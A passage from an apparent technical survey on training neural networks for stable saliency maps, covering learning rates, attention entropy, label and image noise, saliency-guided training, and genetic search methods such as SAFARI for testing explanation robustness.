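| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
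| SAM | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Larger learning rate | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Adversarial training did better than the larger learning rate on both kinds of saliency map for ResNet-18, and the smooth activations did better still. The larger learning rate made integrated gradients slightly less stable than in the baseline. The explicit penalty, one of the best methods on Imagenette, made input gradients much less stable. The larger learning rate came first only on the small transformer. The results table gives no accuracies for these networks, so the 0.02 for the smooth activation after training may come from a network that no longer classifies properly, as happened on Imagenette.

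On STL-10, another small dataset, the larger learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a ResNet-34 from 0.27 to 0.16. It lowered the sensitivity of a small transformer only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.52. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that transformers did not converge reliably on so little data.

### Why attention maps behave differently

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw information from the others. A patch's attention weights set how much it draws from each one, and many people use these weights as a saliency map. A softmax makes the weights positive and has them add up to 1.

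The entropy of the weights limits how far the map can move. Entropy is highest when all patches have equal weight and zero when one patch has all of it. With two patches and no restriction, the map can move from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of 1.41. If the entropy can't fall below 0.673, each weight has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the map can move by at most 0.28. In general, the lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further an attacker can move the map (Proposition 2 of the paper).

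A larger learning rate lowers that minimum. It produces larger values in the matrices that generate the attention scores, which spreads the scores apart, and the softmax turns a wider spread into more concentrated weights. In the first layer of the ViT-B/16, average entropy fell from 5.3, almost the maximum, at a learning rate of 0.001 to about 4.0 at 0.45. The maps became more focused, which many viewers prefer, but they could also change more.

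The proposition explains why stability may get worse but doesn't show that it must, because an attack may not be able to use the extra room to change. The average entropy on clean images is also a poor predictor of the minimum entropy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the baseline transformer's average entropy was within 0.0001 of the maximum, yet the sensitivity of its last-layer attention map was 0.91.

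To test whether the softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with unnormalised kernelised attention. This method applies a GELU function to each entry of the query and key matrices, multiplies the two matrices, and uses the products as attention weights without making them add up to 1. The table gives the sensitivity of five kinds of attention map on Imagenette. Two of these, rollout and flow, trace attention through successive layers.

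| Attention map | Softmax, baseline | Softmax, larger rate | Kernelised, baseline | Kernelised, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax attention, the larger learning rate improved none of the maps and made rollout about three times as sensitive. With kernelised attention, it improved three of the five maps, which supports the view that normalisation prevents the gain. However, the kernelised maps were much less stable to begin with, and even with the larger learning rate, four of the five were less stable than those of the ordinary softmax baseline. Someone who wants stable attention maps would do better to keep softmax and the small learning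 rate, although accuracy would be 6 points lower.

The pattern also has exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the larger learning rate improved three of the five softmax maps, and last-layer sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Kernelised attention improved with the larger learning rate only when it used GELU. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, less uniform attention still went with higher sensitivity, and the paper doesn't explain why. Mehrpanah and colleagues present kernelised attention as a test of their explanation, not as a finished remedy.

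Changing the attention mechanism also prevents users from starting with pretrained weights, which matters because transformers need a lot of data. All the networks in the paper were small or trained from scratch on small datasets, and all the comparisons are the paper's own. The paper leaves ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work.

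## Training on noisy labels, noisy images and masked images

A larger learning rate leads SGD to flatter regions of the loss, and random noise in the labels should do the same. If flat regions give stable saliency maps, flipping some labels at random during training might help. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that deliberately adds label noise and measures saliency stability.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports the closest experiment, a data randomisation test. It permuted all the training labels, trained a network to fit more than 95% of them, and compared that network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. This tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned, but not how one network's map changes when the image changes.

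### Fresh and fixed label noise

Fresh label noise means redrawing the random label flips throughout training. An image may have the wrong label in one epoch and the right one in the next, so the network has no single wrong answer to memorise. With fixed label noise, the wrong labels never change, and a large enough network eventually memorises them.

*Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (Gündel and Maier, 2019) compared the two by training a network to detect tuberculosis on 800 chest X-rays. The network's AUC was 0.924 with clean labels. Most of the fixed-noise figures below are derived from the gains the paper reports.

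| Labels flipped | AUC, fixed noise | AUC, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 20% | 0.835 | 0.917 |
| 30% | 0.809 | 0.888 |
| 40% | 0.791 | 0.905 |
| 50% | 0.775 | 0.639 |

Flipping labels afresh in every epoch did much less damage at rates from 20% to 40%. It even helped when the dataset already had fixed errors. With 30% fixed errors, fresh flips at a rate of 25% raised the AUC from 0.809 to 0.918, even though 40% of labels were then wrong in each epoch. Gündel and Maier attribute the gain to the flips that corrected wrong labels. But a mislabelled image still had its wrong label in three epochs out of four, so the extra noise more likely helped by hindering memorisation.

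The figures are rough because the test set had only about 160 images. Labels carry no information about the disease when half of them are flipped, so an AUC of 0.775 must come from chance or from choosing the best epoch on clean validation labels. The experiments did not include saliency maps.

### Why fresh noise favours flat minima

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) analyses SGD with squared loss when random noise shifts each label up or down by $\sigma$ at every step. Once the network fits the true labels perfectly, ordinary SGD stops because the gradient is zero for every example. With label noise $\epsilon_i=\pm\sigma$, the gradient for example $i$ is $-\epsilon_i\nabla_\theta f_i$, so the weights keep fluctuating. They fluctuate most in the directions that change the outputs most, which near a perfect fit are also the directions in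 which the loss is most curved. These fluctuations raise the loss more in a sharp region than in a flat one, so the weights gradually drift towards flatter regions.

Damian and colleagues prove that the drift follows gradient descent on $L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta)$, where

$$R(\theta)=-\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\log\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta^2L(\theta)\Big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

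Here $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $B$ the batch size. For small learning rates, $R$ is about a quarter of the trace of the loss's Hessian. Larger learning rates put extra weight on the sharpest directions. At $\eta=0.1$, an eigenvalue of 2 adds 0.53 to $R$, close to a quarter of its size, while an eigenvalue of 18 adds 11.5, about 64% of its size. By the formula for $\lambda$, noisier labels, a larger learning rate and smaller batches all strengthen the effect. Momentum of 0.9 makes it ten times as strong.

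The theorem assumes that the network's outputs vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out ReLU. It also requires a learning rate below the stability limit, training that starts near a good fit, and a condition on how flat the loss can be near its minima. It guarantees that at some step the weights come close to a stationary point of the regularised loss, but not that they stay there or that the point is the flattest one available.

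The experiments agree with the theory even for a ReLU network. Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from two solutions that fitted the training data perfectly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. They then continued training with fresh flips of 20% of the labels. Test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from the first solution and to within 1% of that level from the second. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose.

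### From flat minima to stable maps

There is therefore good evidence that label noise leads to flatness. The inference from flatness to stable maps has the same gaps here as it does for large learning rates. In the earlier example $f(x)=abx$, label noise would push the two weights towards equal size, which gives a flatter solution with the same saliency map.

Results for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) are another reason for doubt. Damian and colleagues point out that near the learning-rate limit, $R$ acts like a penalty on the largest eigenvalue, which SAM also penalises. In the comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues, SAM made the maps of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 less stable. Training with label noise led to flatter minima for the same type of network on the same dataset.

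Flipping labels also changes which predictions minimize the training loss. With two classes, logistic loss and a flip probability of $p$, the average loss is lowest when the logit for the true class is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. For 20% flips this is 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. Without flips, training keeps pushing the logit up. On average, flips that are redrawn during training have the same effect as label smoothing, a common technique that replaces a label of 1 with a softer target such as 0.8.

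This complicates the inference in two ways. Smaller logits may shrink the input gradient and the input Hessian by the same factor, which would not make the normalised map more stable. The proof that links learning rates to input curvature also drops a term that still matters at a predicted probability of 0.8 and becomes negligible only close to 1.

### What memorised labels do

Fixed errors can make a network's predictions fragile. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove this for any classifier that fits its training labels perfectly. In a simple case of their theorem, the data lie in $N$ equally likely balls, each containing a single class, and each training label is wrong with probability $q$. If the number of training examples is at least

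$$m=\frac{N}{q}\ln\frac{N}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1-\delta$ every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. An attacker who can move an input by twice the radius of a ball can always reach such an example, and the classifier gives the wrong answer there. With 100 balls and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples are enough for a probability of 95%.

Sanyal and colleagues made a dataset from one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 by adding different random noise to each copy and mislabelling some of the copies. With little noise, the copies were too alike for the network to memorise the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. With more noise, it memorised them. At one noise level, test error stayed near zero over a range of label-flip rates, while error under attack rose considerably. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack also rose much faster than ordinary error as the share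 of wrong labels grew.

Memorisation should affect the gradient too. Suppose a network's output is −1 at a mislabelled image and +1 at a distance $r$ on either side of it. The second derivative must then equal $4/r^2$ somewhere along that line. For $r=0.1$ this is 400, and halving the distance quadruples it. However, the curvature may be confined to the area around the mislabelled image, so maps for images far from it could still be stable. Stability tests also exclude perturbations that change the prediction, such as a step from a correctly classified image to a memorised error. Fragile predictions therefore suggest that the maps may be unstable, but the stability of the maps still has to be measured directly.

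The harm also depends on the kind of label error. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem for uniformly random errors, but its experiments suggest that human labellers' mistakes do less harm.

Adversarial training resists memorisation to some extent. Sanyal and colleagues randomised the labels of 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images (15%). An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were randomised. The adversarially trained network still fitted about 8,000 of the randomised labels, although Sanyal and colleagues conclude that robust training ignores label noise.

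### When wrong labels help

Under some conditions, even label errors that stay fixed during training make a model more robust. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features each. Flipping a moderate share of the labels lowered the classifier's robust risk, which is its error rate under the worst permitted perturbation.

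This happened because the classifier could no longer fit all the labels. With clean labels, training without a regulariser finds the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest example. In this setting, that solution spreads its weights over many irrelevant features, although only one feature determined the true label. With enough wrong labels, that solution no longer exists, and training ends at a better one. In the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, by contrast, the harm occurred when networks did fit the wrong labels.

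Donhauser and colleagues say they do not recommend flipping labels. An ordinary ridge penalty on the squared size of the weights gave lower robust risk at every noise level. The result has little bearing on saliency maps, because a linear model's map is already stable.

Fitting wrong labels is not always harmful. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can memorise noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible robust risk, as long as the perturbations are moderate. Their result covers only the predictions of linear models.

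### How to test label noise directly

A direct experiment could train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four ways:

- with clean labels;
- with fresh flips of 10% or 20% of the labels;
- with label smoothing whose targets match the average of those flips;
- with 10% or 20% fixed errors, saving the network before and after it memorises them.

Label smoothing is the most important control, because it has the same average loss as fresh flips but none of the randomness. If fresh flips led to a flatter solution and steadier maps than label smoothing, the noise itself would be the likely cause. If the maps were equally stable, any gain over clean labels would come from the softer targets. With fixed label errors, sensitivity should rise as the network memorises them, especially for test images close to a mislabelled training image. Comparing these networks with clean-label networks saved at the same steps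 would show how much of the rise comes from longer training.

The main measure should be attribution sensitivity under attack, because it uses normalised maps and so ignores changes in scale. The test should use images that every network classifies correctly, and should also measure the effect of random noise. Relative output stability (ROS), which Bhusal and colleagues used, would be a poor substitute, because fresh label flips keep the logits small, which could worsen the ROS score even if the maps change no more than before. If the inference fails, measuring the trace of the weight Hessian and the ratio of input curvature to gradient size would show which step is wrong.

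Each setting needs several runs because saliency maps can differ noticeably between networks trained identically except for the random seed, as *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) shows. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that SmoothGrad can reduce this variation, but SmoothGrad could also hide the effect of the labels. The learning rate needs to vary too, because it affects flatness both directly and through $\lambda$.

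With seven settings, three learning rates and five seeds, the experiment needs 105 runs. An ordinary CIFAR-10 run took about 47 minutes in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021). At that speed, the runs would take about three and a half days on one GPU, plus extra time for networks that are slow to memorise their labels.

### Noise in the images

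Training on noisy images needs no wrong labels, but the type of noise matters. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that adversarial perturbations can introduce hidden label noise, because a perturbed image can become ambiguous while training still uses its original label. When they trained on a fixed set of strongly perturbed CIFAR-10 images, test error eventually rose again, a sign of overfitting. Gaussian noise did not cause this, even at a strength of 80 on the 0–255 scale.

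For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(x+\nu)\approx\mathcal L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2\mathcal L(x).$$

When the loss is $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$ and the model fits the data well, the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input is about $\|\nabla_xf\|^2$. Training on noisy images therefore acts like a penalty on gradient size, and it can fail to stop a small gradient from changing direction quickly.

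In Interpretable Neighborhood Noise Training (*INNT*), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) train a network on clean and noisy images, with a second loss term that penalises the distance between its activations for the two. They use Gaussian noise and "neighbourhood noise", which they generate by sampling at random from a tiny area around each pixel.

The table gives the average drop for three networks tested on noisy images. Average drop normally means the fall in a network's confidence when it is given only the highlighted part of the image, and a lower value is better.

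| Noise | Network | Ordinary training | Noise training | INNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ResNet | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| | AlexNet | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Neighbourhood | ResNet | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| | VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| | AlexNet | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

INNT did best in every row, but noise training without the penalty accounts for 58% to 94% of the improvement. The penalty contributes most on the ResNet.

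Average drop measures whether the map of a noisy image is faithful, not whether it matches the map of the clean image. The paper also reports a localisation error called AEPE, which INNT lowered from 0.116 to 0.080 on the ResNet with Gaussian noise. If AEPE compares highlighted positions in the clean and noisy images, it measures stability, though only under the kind of random noise the network has trained on. Noise training alone raised AEPE to 0.1277, but the paper gives the same figure for the ordinary ResNet under neighbourhood noise, so one of the two may be a copying error.

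Much of the apparent gain could come from more stable predictions. On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs, Gaussian noise reduced the ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 81.5% to 31.8%, so it changed the prediction for at least 49.7% of the images. A proper stability test would exclude images whose predictions changed.

With INNT, the ResNet had an accuracy of 74.1% on noisy bird images and 78.3% on clean ones, the latter 3 points lower than with ordinary training. AlexNet's accuracy on clean images fell from 61.0% to 49.6% with noise training but only to 57.9% with INNT. On CIFAR-10, INNT lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean images by 1 point. The paper reports no training times. Processing both a clean and a noisy copy of each image roughly doubles the number of passes, but a penalty on activations needs no second derivatives.

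### Saliency-guided training

Saliency-guided training changes only the pixels that seem unimportant. At each training step, Ismail and colleagues compute the input gradient, choose the $k$ features with the lowest scores and replace them with random values from the normal range of each feature. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the masked input and $f$ gives the class probabilities. The second term pushes the network to give the same prediction with and without the masked features. A weight of $\lambda=1$ worked well in all their experiments, but $k$ depends on the dataset.

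Taken literally, the published formula masks the features with the most negative gradients. These features can be highly influential, according to the paper, so the method makes sense only if the code ranks features by the absolute value of their gradients.

Masking may make the maps more stable. In the two-neuron ReLU network from the first section, the gradient at $(0.05,-0.05)$ is $(1,0)$, so training would mask the second feature. Any positive random value there switches on the second neuron and changes the output, which the loss penalises. The input Hessian is zero at this point, so a curvature penalty on the output would miss this change. But the masking term does not directly limit how the gradients of the remaining features change, and these features dominate the map.

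Ismail and colleagues tested whether the maps were cleaner and more faithful, but not whether they were stable. On image datasets, more gradients were close to zero and the maps showed less of the background. On MNIST, removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered accuracy faster than with ordinary training. For film reviews, removing the words that the input gradient ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 with ordinary training.

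The results were mixed on artificial time series, where the informative features are known. The input gradient's precision, measured relative to a random ranking, rose from 0.106 to 0.168 for a convolutional network. But precision fell for five of the six saliency methods when the model was a transformer.

The method needs twice the memory and much more time. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took about 75 seconds instead of 24, and training needed 124 epochs instead of 118, so a full run took about 155 minutes, more than three times as long as usual.

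Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency-guided training also protects predictions. When they attacked MNIST networks with a single gradient step of size 0.25, accuracy was 27.9% after ordinary training and 51.8% after saliency-guided training with a masking setting of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, saliency-guided training improved accuracy by more than 20 points under a similar attack of size 0.025. They note that this contradicts an earlier finding.

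They also combined the method with adversarial training. Their version attacks the image first and then masks the attacked image, while *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) masks first. Writing $x'$ for the attacked image and $\tilde x'$ for its masked copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)+\mathcal L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x')\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

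Under a multi-step attack of size 0.2 on MNIST, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, single-step | 8.3% |
| Saliency-guided | 49.1% |
| Masking, then attack | 49.0% |
| Attack, then masking | 55.7% |

The adversarial baseline is too weak for a fair comparison, since it did worse than ordinary training. In the 2019 experiments on Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR), an MNIST network trained with multi-step adversarial training kept 92.5% accuracy under a larger attack of size 0.3. All three attacks that Guesmi and colleagues used also follow the input gradient, which saliency-guided training shrinks for many pixels, so the attacks may have become less effective without the network becoming equally robust. Testing with an attack that does not use gradients would help to check this.

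Guesmi and colleagues show heat maps for a few images, and the combined method's maps focus more closely on the object. They do not measure how much the maps change under attack, so their robustness figures apply only to the predictions.

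## Genetic and other search methods

Penalties, adversarial training and noise all work through gradient descent, which calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights accordingly. A search instead generates candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones and varies them to make new candidates. It needs no derivatives, so it can use any score a computer can calculate, even when a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero.

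Researchers have used search in this field for three different purposes. SAFARI tests a trained network, without optimising it, by searching for the slightly altered image that most disturbs its saliency map. Hyperparameter tuning and architecture search try different training recipes or network designs and choose among the trained results. Multi-objective feature attribution explanation (MOFAE) uses search to build the model that produces the explanations, while the network that makes the predictions stays fixed.

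### How SAFARI finds damaging images

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2023, search separately around each test image. Their genetic algorithm has five parts:

1. Initialisation creates 1,000 copies of the image, each with different random changes within the permitted bound.
2. A fitness function gives each copy a high score if its saliency map differs strongly from the original map and its predicted label is unchanged.
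3. Selection picks parents at random, with a probability proportional to fitness.
4. Crossover takes two parents and swaps a random half of their pixels to make two children.
5. Mutation changes some of the children's pixels at random, within the bound.

The next generation comes from both parents and children, and the cycle repeats 500 times. Crossover is useful when two parents change the saliency map by altering different pixels, because a child can inherit both alterations.

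The fitness function also handles the constraint on the prediction. Write $r$ for the Pearson correlation between the maps of the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. The fitness is

$$\mathcal F(x') = \frac{I_c}{r},$$

where $I_c$ is 1 if the label is unchanged and −1 if it is not. Copies that change the label therefore score below all the others and tend to die out. Four invented candidates show the effect:

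| Candidate | Label unchanged | Correlation of maps | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 | 1.25 | 15% |
| B | yes | 0.5 | 2 | 24% |
| C | yes | 0.2 | 5 | 61% |
| D | no | 0.1 | −10 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the code gives candidate D no chance of being selected. The published selection formula divides each fitness value by the sum of all fitness values, which doesn't give valid probabilities when some are negative.

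A full search runs for 1,000 generations with a population of 500, so it scores 500,000 altered images for every test image. Each score requires a prediction and a saliency map. Grading a network on 100 test images therefore means scoring 50 million altered images. Fewer generations are enough in at least some cases. On one test image from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the result settled after about 300 generations, and populations above 500 brought little improvement.

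With the same number of samples, the genetic algorithm found a worst-case disturbance about 6 times as large as random sampling did on MNIST, 72 times on CIFAR-10 and nearly 250 times on CelebA, measured by the mean squared difference between maps. Random sampling is a weak baseline, however, because random changes disturb a map much less than the worst change does. Huang and colleagues did not compare their search with a gradient-based attack, which might find worse disturbances with far fewer evaluations. Their method is most useful for explanations that have no usable gradient, such as those from LIME and SHAP, which are computed by perturbing the input and measuring how the output changes.

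### How subset simulation estimates rare failures

The genetic algorithm finds one very bad image, but it doesn't show how common such images are. SAFARI also estimates the probability that a random change within the bound keeps the label but gives an inconsistent map. Huang and colleagues call a map inconsistent if its correlation with the original map is below 0.4.

If that happens once in 100,000 draws, plain sampling needs millions of draws for a reliable estimate. Subset simulation breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $F_1$ contain all permitted images, and let each later set $F_i$ contain only those whose maps differ from the original by more than a rising threshold. The probability of the final set $F_m$ is

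$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\prod_{i=2}^{m}P(F_i\mid F_{i-1}).$$

The method draws a batch of random images and sets the first threshold so that about 10% of them exceed it. It then starts random walks from the images above the threshold, rejecting any step that falls below it. After 250 steps, the walks have produced a full new batch above the threshold, and the method sets the next threshold so that about 10% of the new batch exceeds it. Five such stages give an estimated probability of $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. The method stops when it reaches the failure of interest or when the natural logarithm of the estimate falls below −100, a probability of about $10^{-43}$.

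For MNIST failures with a probability of about 5 in a million, the paper reports that subset simulation needs 15,000 samples and plain sampling needs 11.3 million. But the 15,000 appears to count only the image at the end of each walk. The samples come in six batches of 2,500, and in five of those batches each sample requires a walk of 250 steps, with a new prediction and a new map at every step. That makes about 3.1 million evaluations, so subset simulation reduces the number needed by a factor of about 4 rather than 750. The reduction is much greater for very rare failures. For one set of CelebA images, the same count gives about 8 million evaluations, compared with 929 trillion for plain sampling.

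### Results for five training schemes

Huang and colleagues used both methods to compare ordinary training, adversarial training, and training with a penalty on the input gradient, the input Hessian, or both. They tested each network only after training it, so the genetic algorithm did not affect the weight updates.

Running a full search on every training image would have been far too slow. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, took 0.09 seconds to compute 1,000 maps on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a full search takes about 45 seconds per image, and a single pass through the 50,000 training images would take 26 days.

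The table gives accuracy on test images, the average correlation between the original map and the worst one found, and the average natural logarithm of the failure probability. A higher correlation and a lower logarithm are better. The paper doesn't name the attribution method for this comparison, but the numbers resemble its results for gradient × input.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Worst-case correlation | Log probability of failure |
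|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.06 | −3.9 |
| | Gradient penalty | 98.9% | 0.10 | −15.7 |
| | Hessian penalty | 98.9% | 0.17 | −21.3 |
| | Both penalties | – | 0.20 | −23.8 |
| | Adversarial | 98.9% | 0.21 | −28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.8% | 0.02 | −18.6 |
| | Gradient penalty | 87.6% | 0.01 | −21.8 |
| | Hessian penalty | 77.9% | 0.08 | −99.2 |
| | Both penalties | – | 0.06 | −98.5 |
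| | Adversarial | 70.3% | 0.25 | −100 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 91.7% | 0.08 | −21.6 |
| | Gradient penalty | 91.2% | 0.06 | −70.2 |
| | Hessian penalty | 90.4% | 0.09 | −100 |
| | Both penalties | – | 0.06 | −100 |
| | Adversarial | 78.9% | 0.55 | −100 |

Training made failures much rarer but seldom eliminated them. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the typical probability of failure from about 1 in 50 with ordinary training to about 1 in 3 trillion, but the search still found images whose maps had an average correlation of 0.21 with the original. Only the adversarially trained CelebA network had an average worst-case correlation above the paper's threshold of 0.4.

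The Hessian penalty shows the difference between the two measures most clearly. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and made random failures too rare to estimate, but the worst-case correlation only rose from 0.08 to 0.09. This fits the earlier analysis of the penalty, which limits the average effect of random noise more directly than the effect of the worst change. The resulting network could be adequate for a user worried about camera noise, but it adds almost no protection against deliberate manipulation.

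Adversarial training gives the best worst-case results on all three datasets, and Huang and colleagues recommend it for improving both predictions and saliency maps. They acknowledge that it lowers accuracy, by 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.8 on CelebA. They list only one network per scheme and dataset, so the table does not show which scheme would be best at equal accuracy. The gradient penalty had little effect on CIFAR-10, perhaps only because it was too weak.

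A second search looks for the opposite failure, a wrong prediction with an unchanged map. It first raises the prediction loss. Once more than half of the population is misclassified, it favours images whose maps resemble the original map. This failure is outside the definition of stability used here, but it could help an attacker hide a misclassification. Adversarial training reduced these maps' similarity to the original maps from 0.93 to 0.59 on MNIST, but only by about 0.05 on the other two datasets.

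### What the network does not control

Huang and colleagues conclude that unstable explanations come from the geometry of the network rather than the attribution method, so the most effective remedy is to train a better network. Their own results for LIME are evidence against this conclusion. LIME divides an image into about 40 segments and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. On MNIST, its worst-case correlation was close to zero, and about two thirds of random changes produced an inconsistent map.

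When the team reused the original image's segments for the altered image, the worst-case correlation rose to 0.36 and the log probability of failure fell from −0.4 to −34. The network was the same in both tests, so most of the instability came from the segmentation, which training the network differently would not fix. On CIFAR-10, fixed segments also made random failures very rare, but the worst-case correlation stayed near zero.

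The choice of architecture matters too. The next table compares four networks trained on CIFAR-10, using gradient × input maps.

| Architecture | Worst-case correlation | Log probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.017 | −20.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.055 | −12.8 |
| VGG16 | 0.077 | −14.4 |
| DLA | 0.074 | −8.5 |

On this dataset, switching from ResNet-20 to VGG16 raised the worst-case correlation about as much as the Hessian penalty did. But ResNet-20, which had the lowest worst-case correlation of the four models, failed least often. Anyone choosing among trained models therefore has to decide which kind of stability to select for and how much accuracy to give up for it.

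### Pareto fronts

When a search has two goals, there is usually no single best model. Take three invented models, with attribution sensitivity as the measure of stability:

| Model | Accuracy | Attribution sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 0.20 |
| C | 89% | 0.30 |

Model B beats C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. A is more accurate than B but less stable, so neither beats the other on both measures. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of models that no other candidate improves on in one respect without being worse in another. The front does not determine which of the two to choose. That depends on whether B's 0.30 lower sensitivity is worth losing 2 points of accuracy.

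The alternative is to combine both goals in one score and choose their relative weights in advance. B scores higher than A if a 0.1 drop in sensitivity counts as much as one point of accuracy, but lower if it counts as much as half a point.

The same reasoning applies to the CIFAR-10 networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained. Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability, so their ordinary ReLU network is not on the Pareto front.

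### Tuning for agreement between explanations

In *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025) included explanations in their search for good training settings. Their networks predict California house prices from eight features, such as a house's age and location. The search covers network width, number of epochs, batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, activation function and optimiser.

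Training a network for every possible combination would take too long, so the search builds a Kriging model, a statistical model of the results so far that is quick to evaluate. It starts with 20 settings spread across the search space. Differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm, then looks for the settings that score highest under the Kriging model. The search trains networks with those settings, adds the results to the data and updates the Kriging model. It is limited to 60 evaluations and tests each setting twice to reduce the effect of chance. Gradient descent still trains the networks' weights.

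The two objectives are a low mean squared error and high "XAI consistency", where XAI stands for explainable AI. To measure consistency, the team computes attributions with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, and KernelSHAP estimates a feature's average contribution across many subsets of features. The team averages each method's attributions over the dataset, ranks the eight features and takes the mean Spearman correlation between the three rankings. A consistency of 1 means all three methods rank the features in the same order.

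They ran three searches: one for low error alone, one that gave error and consistency equal weight, and one that used a desirability function. This function converts each objective to a value between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean. An error of 0.7 or a consistency of 0.5 converts to 0, which makes the overall score 0. The network from the error-only search scores 0.19 and the one from the desirability search scores 0.84, although their validation errors are nearly identical.

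| Search objective | Consistency, validation | Consistency, test | Error, validation | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.524 | 0.826 | 0.269 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.359 |
| Desirability | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.267 | 0.346 |

With eight features, a consistency of 0.984 means that two methods agree completely and the third swaps two neighbouring features. The improvement in agreement is therefore large, but the error on new data was 30% to 35% higher than with the error-only search. In dollars, the typical error rose from about $52,000 to nearly $60,000.

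The search was noisy. On the validation data, the network from the desirability search was as consistent as the best network from the equal-weights search and had a lower error, so the equal-weights search missed a network that scored better on its own objective. The error-only network's consistency changed from 0.524 to 0.826 between two random samples of the same housing data. With only one search per objective, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in test error is due to chance.

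Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein describe three regions: one where networks are accurate but the attribution methods disagree, one where networks have high errors and comparatively low agreement, and a trade-off region between them with high agreement and reasonable accuracy. In a separate sample of 100 settings, the most accurate network had an error of about 0.2 and a consistency of only 35%, but consistency above 95% was possible without a much larger error.

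All networks in that sample with an error above 0.5 had a consistency of at least 75%, so the three methods agreed more on these inaccurate networks than on the most accurate one. This is probably because the methods agree most easily on simple functions. For a linear model $w^\top x$ with an all-zero baseline, all three give feature $i$ the score $w_i x_i$. Selecting for agreement may therefore favour networks that are closer to linear, which would also tend to make their saliency maps more stable.

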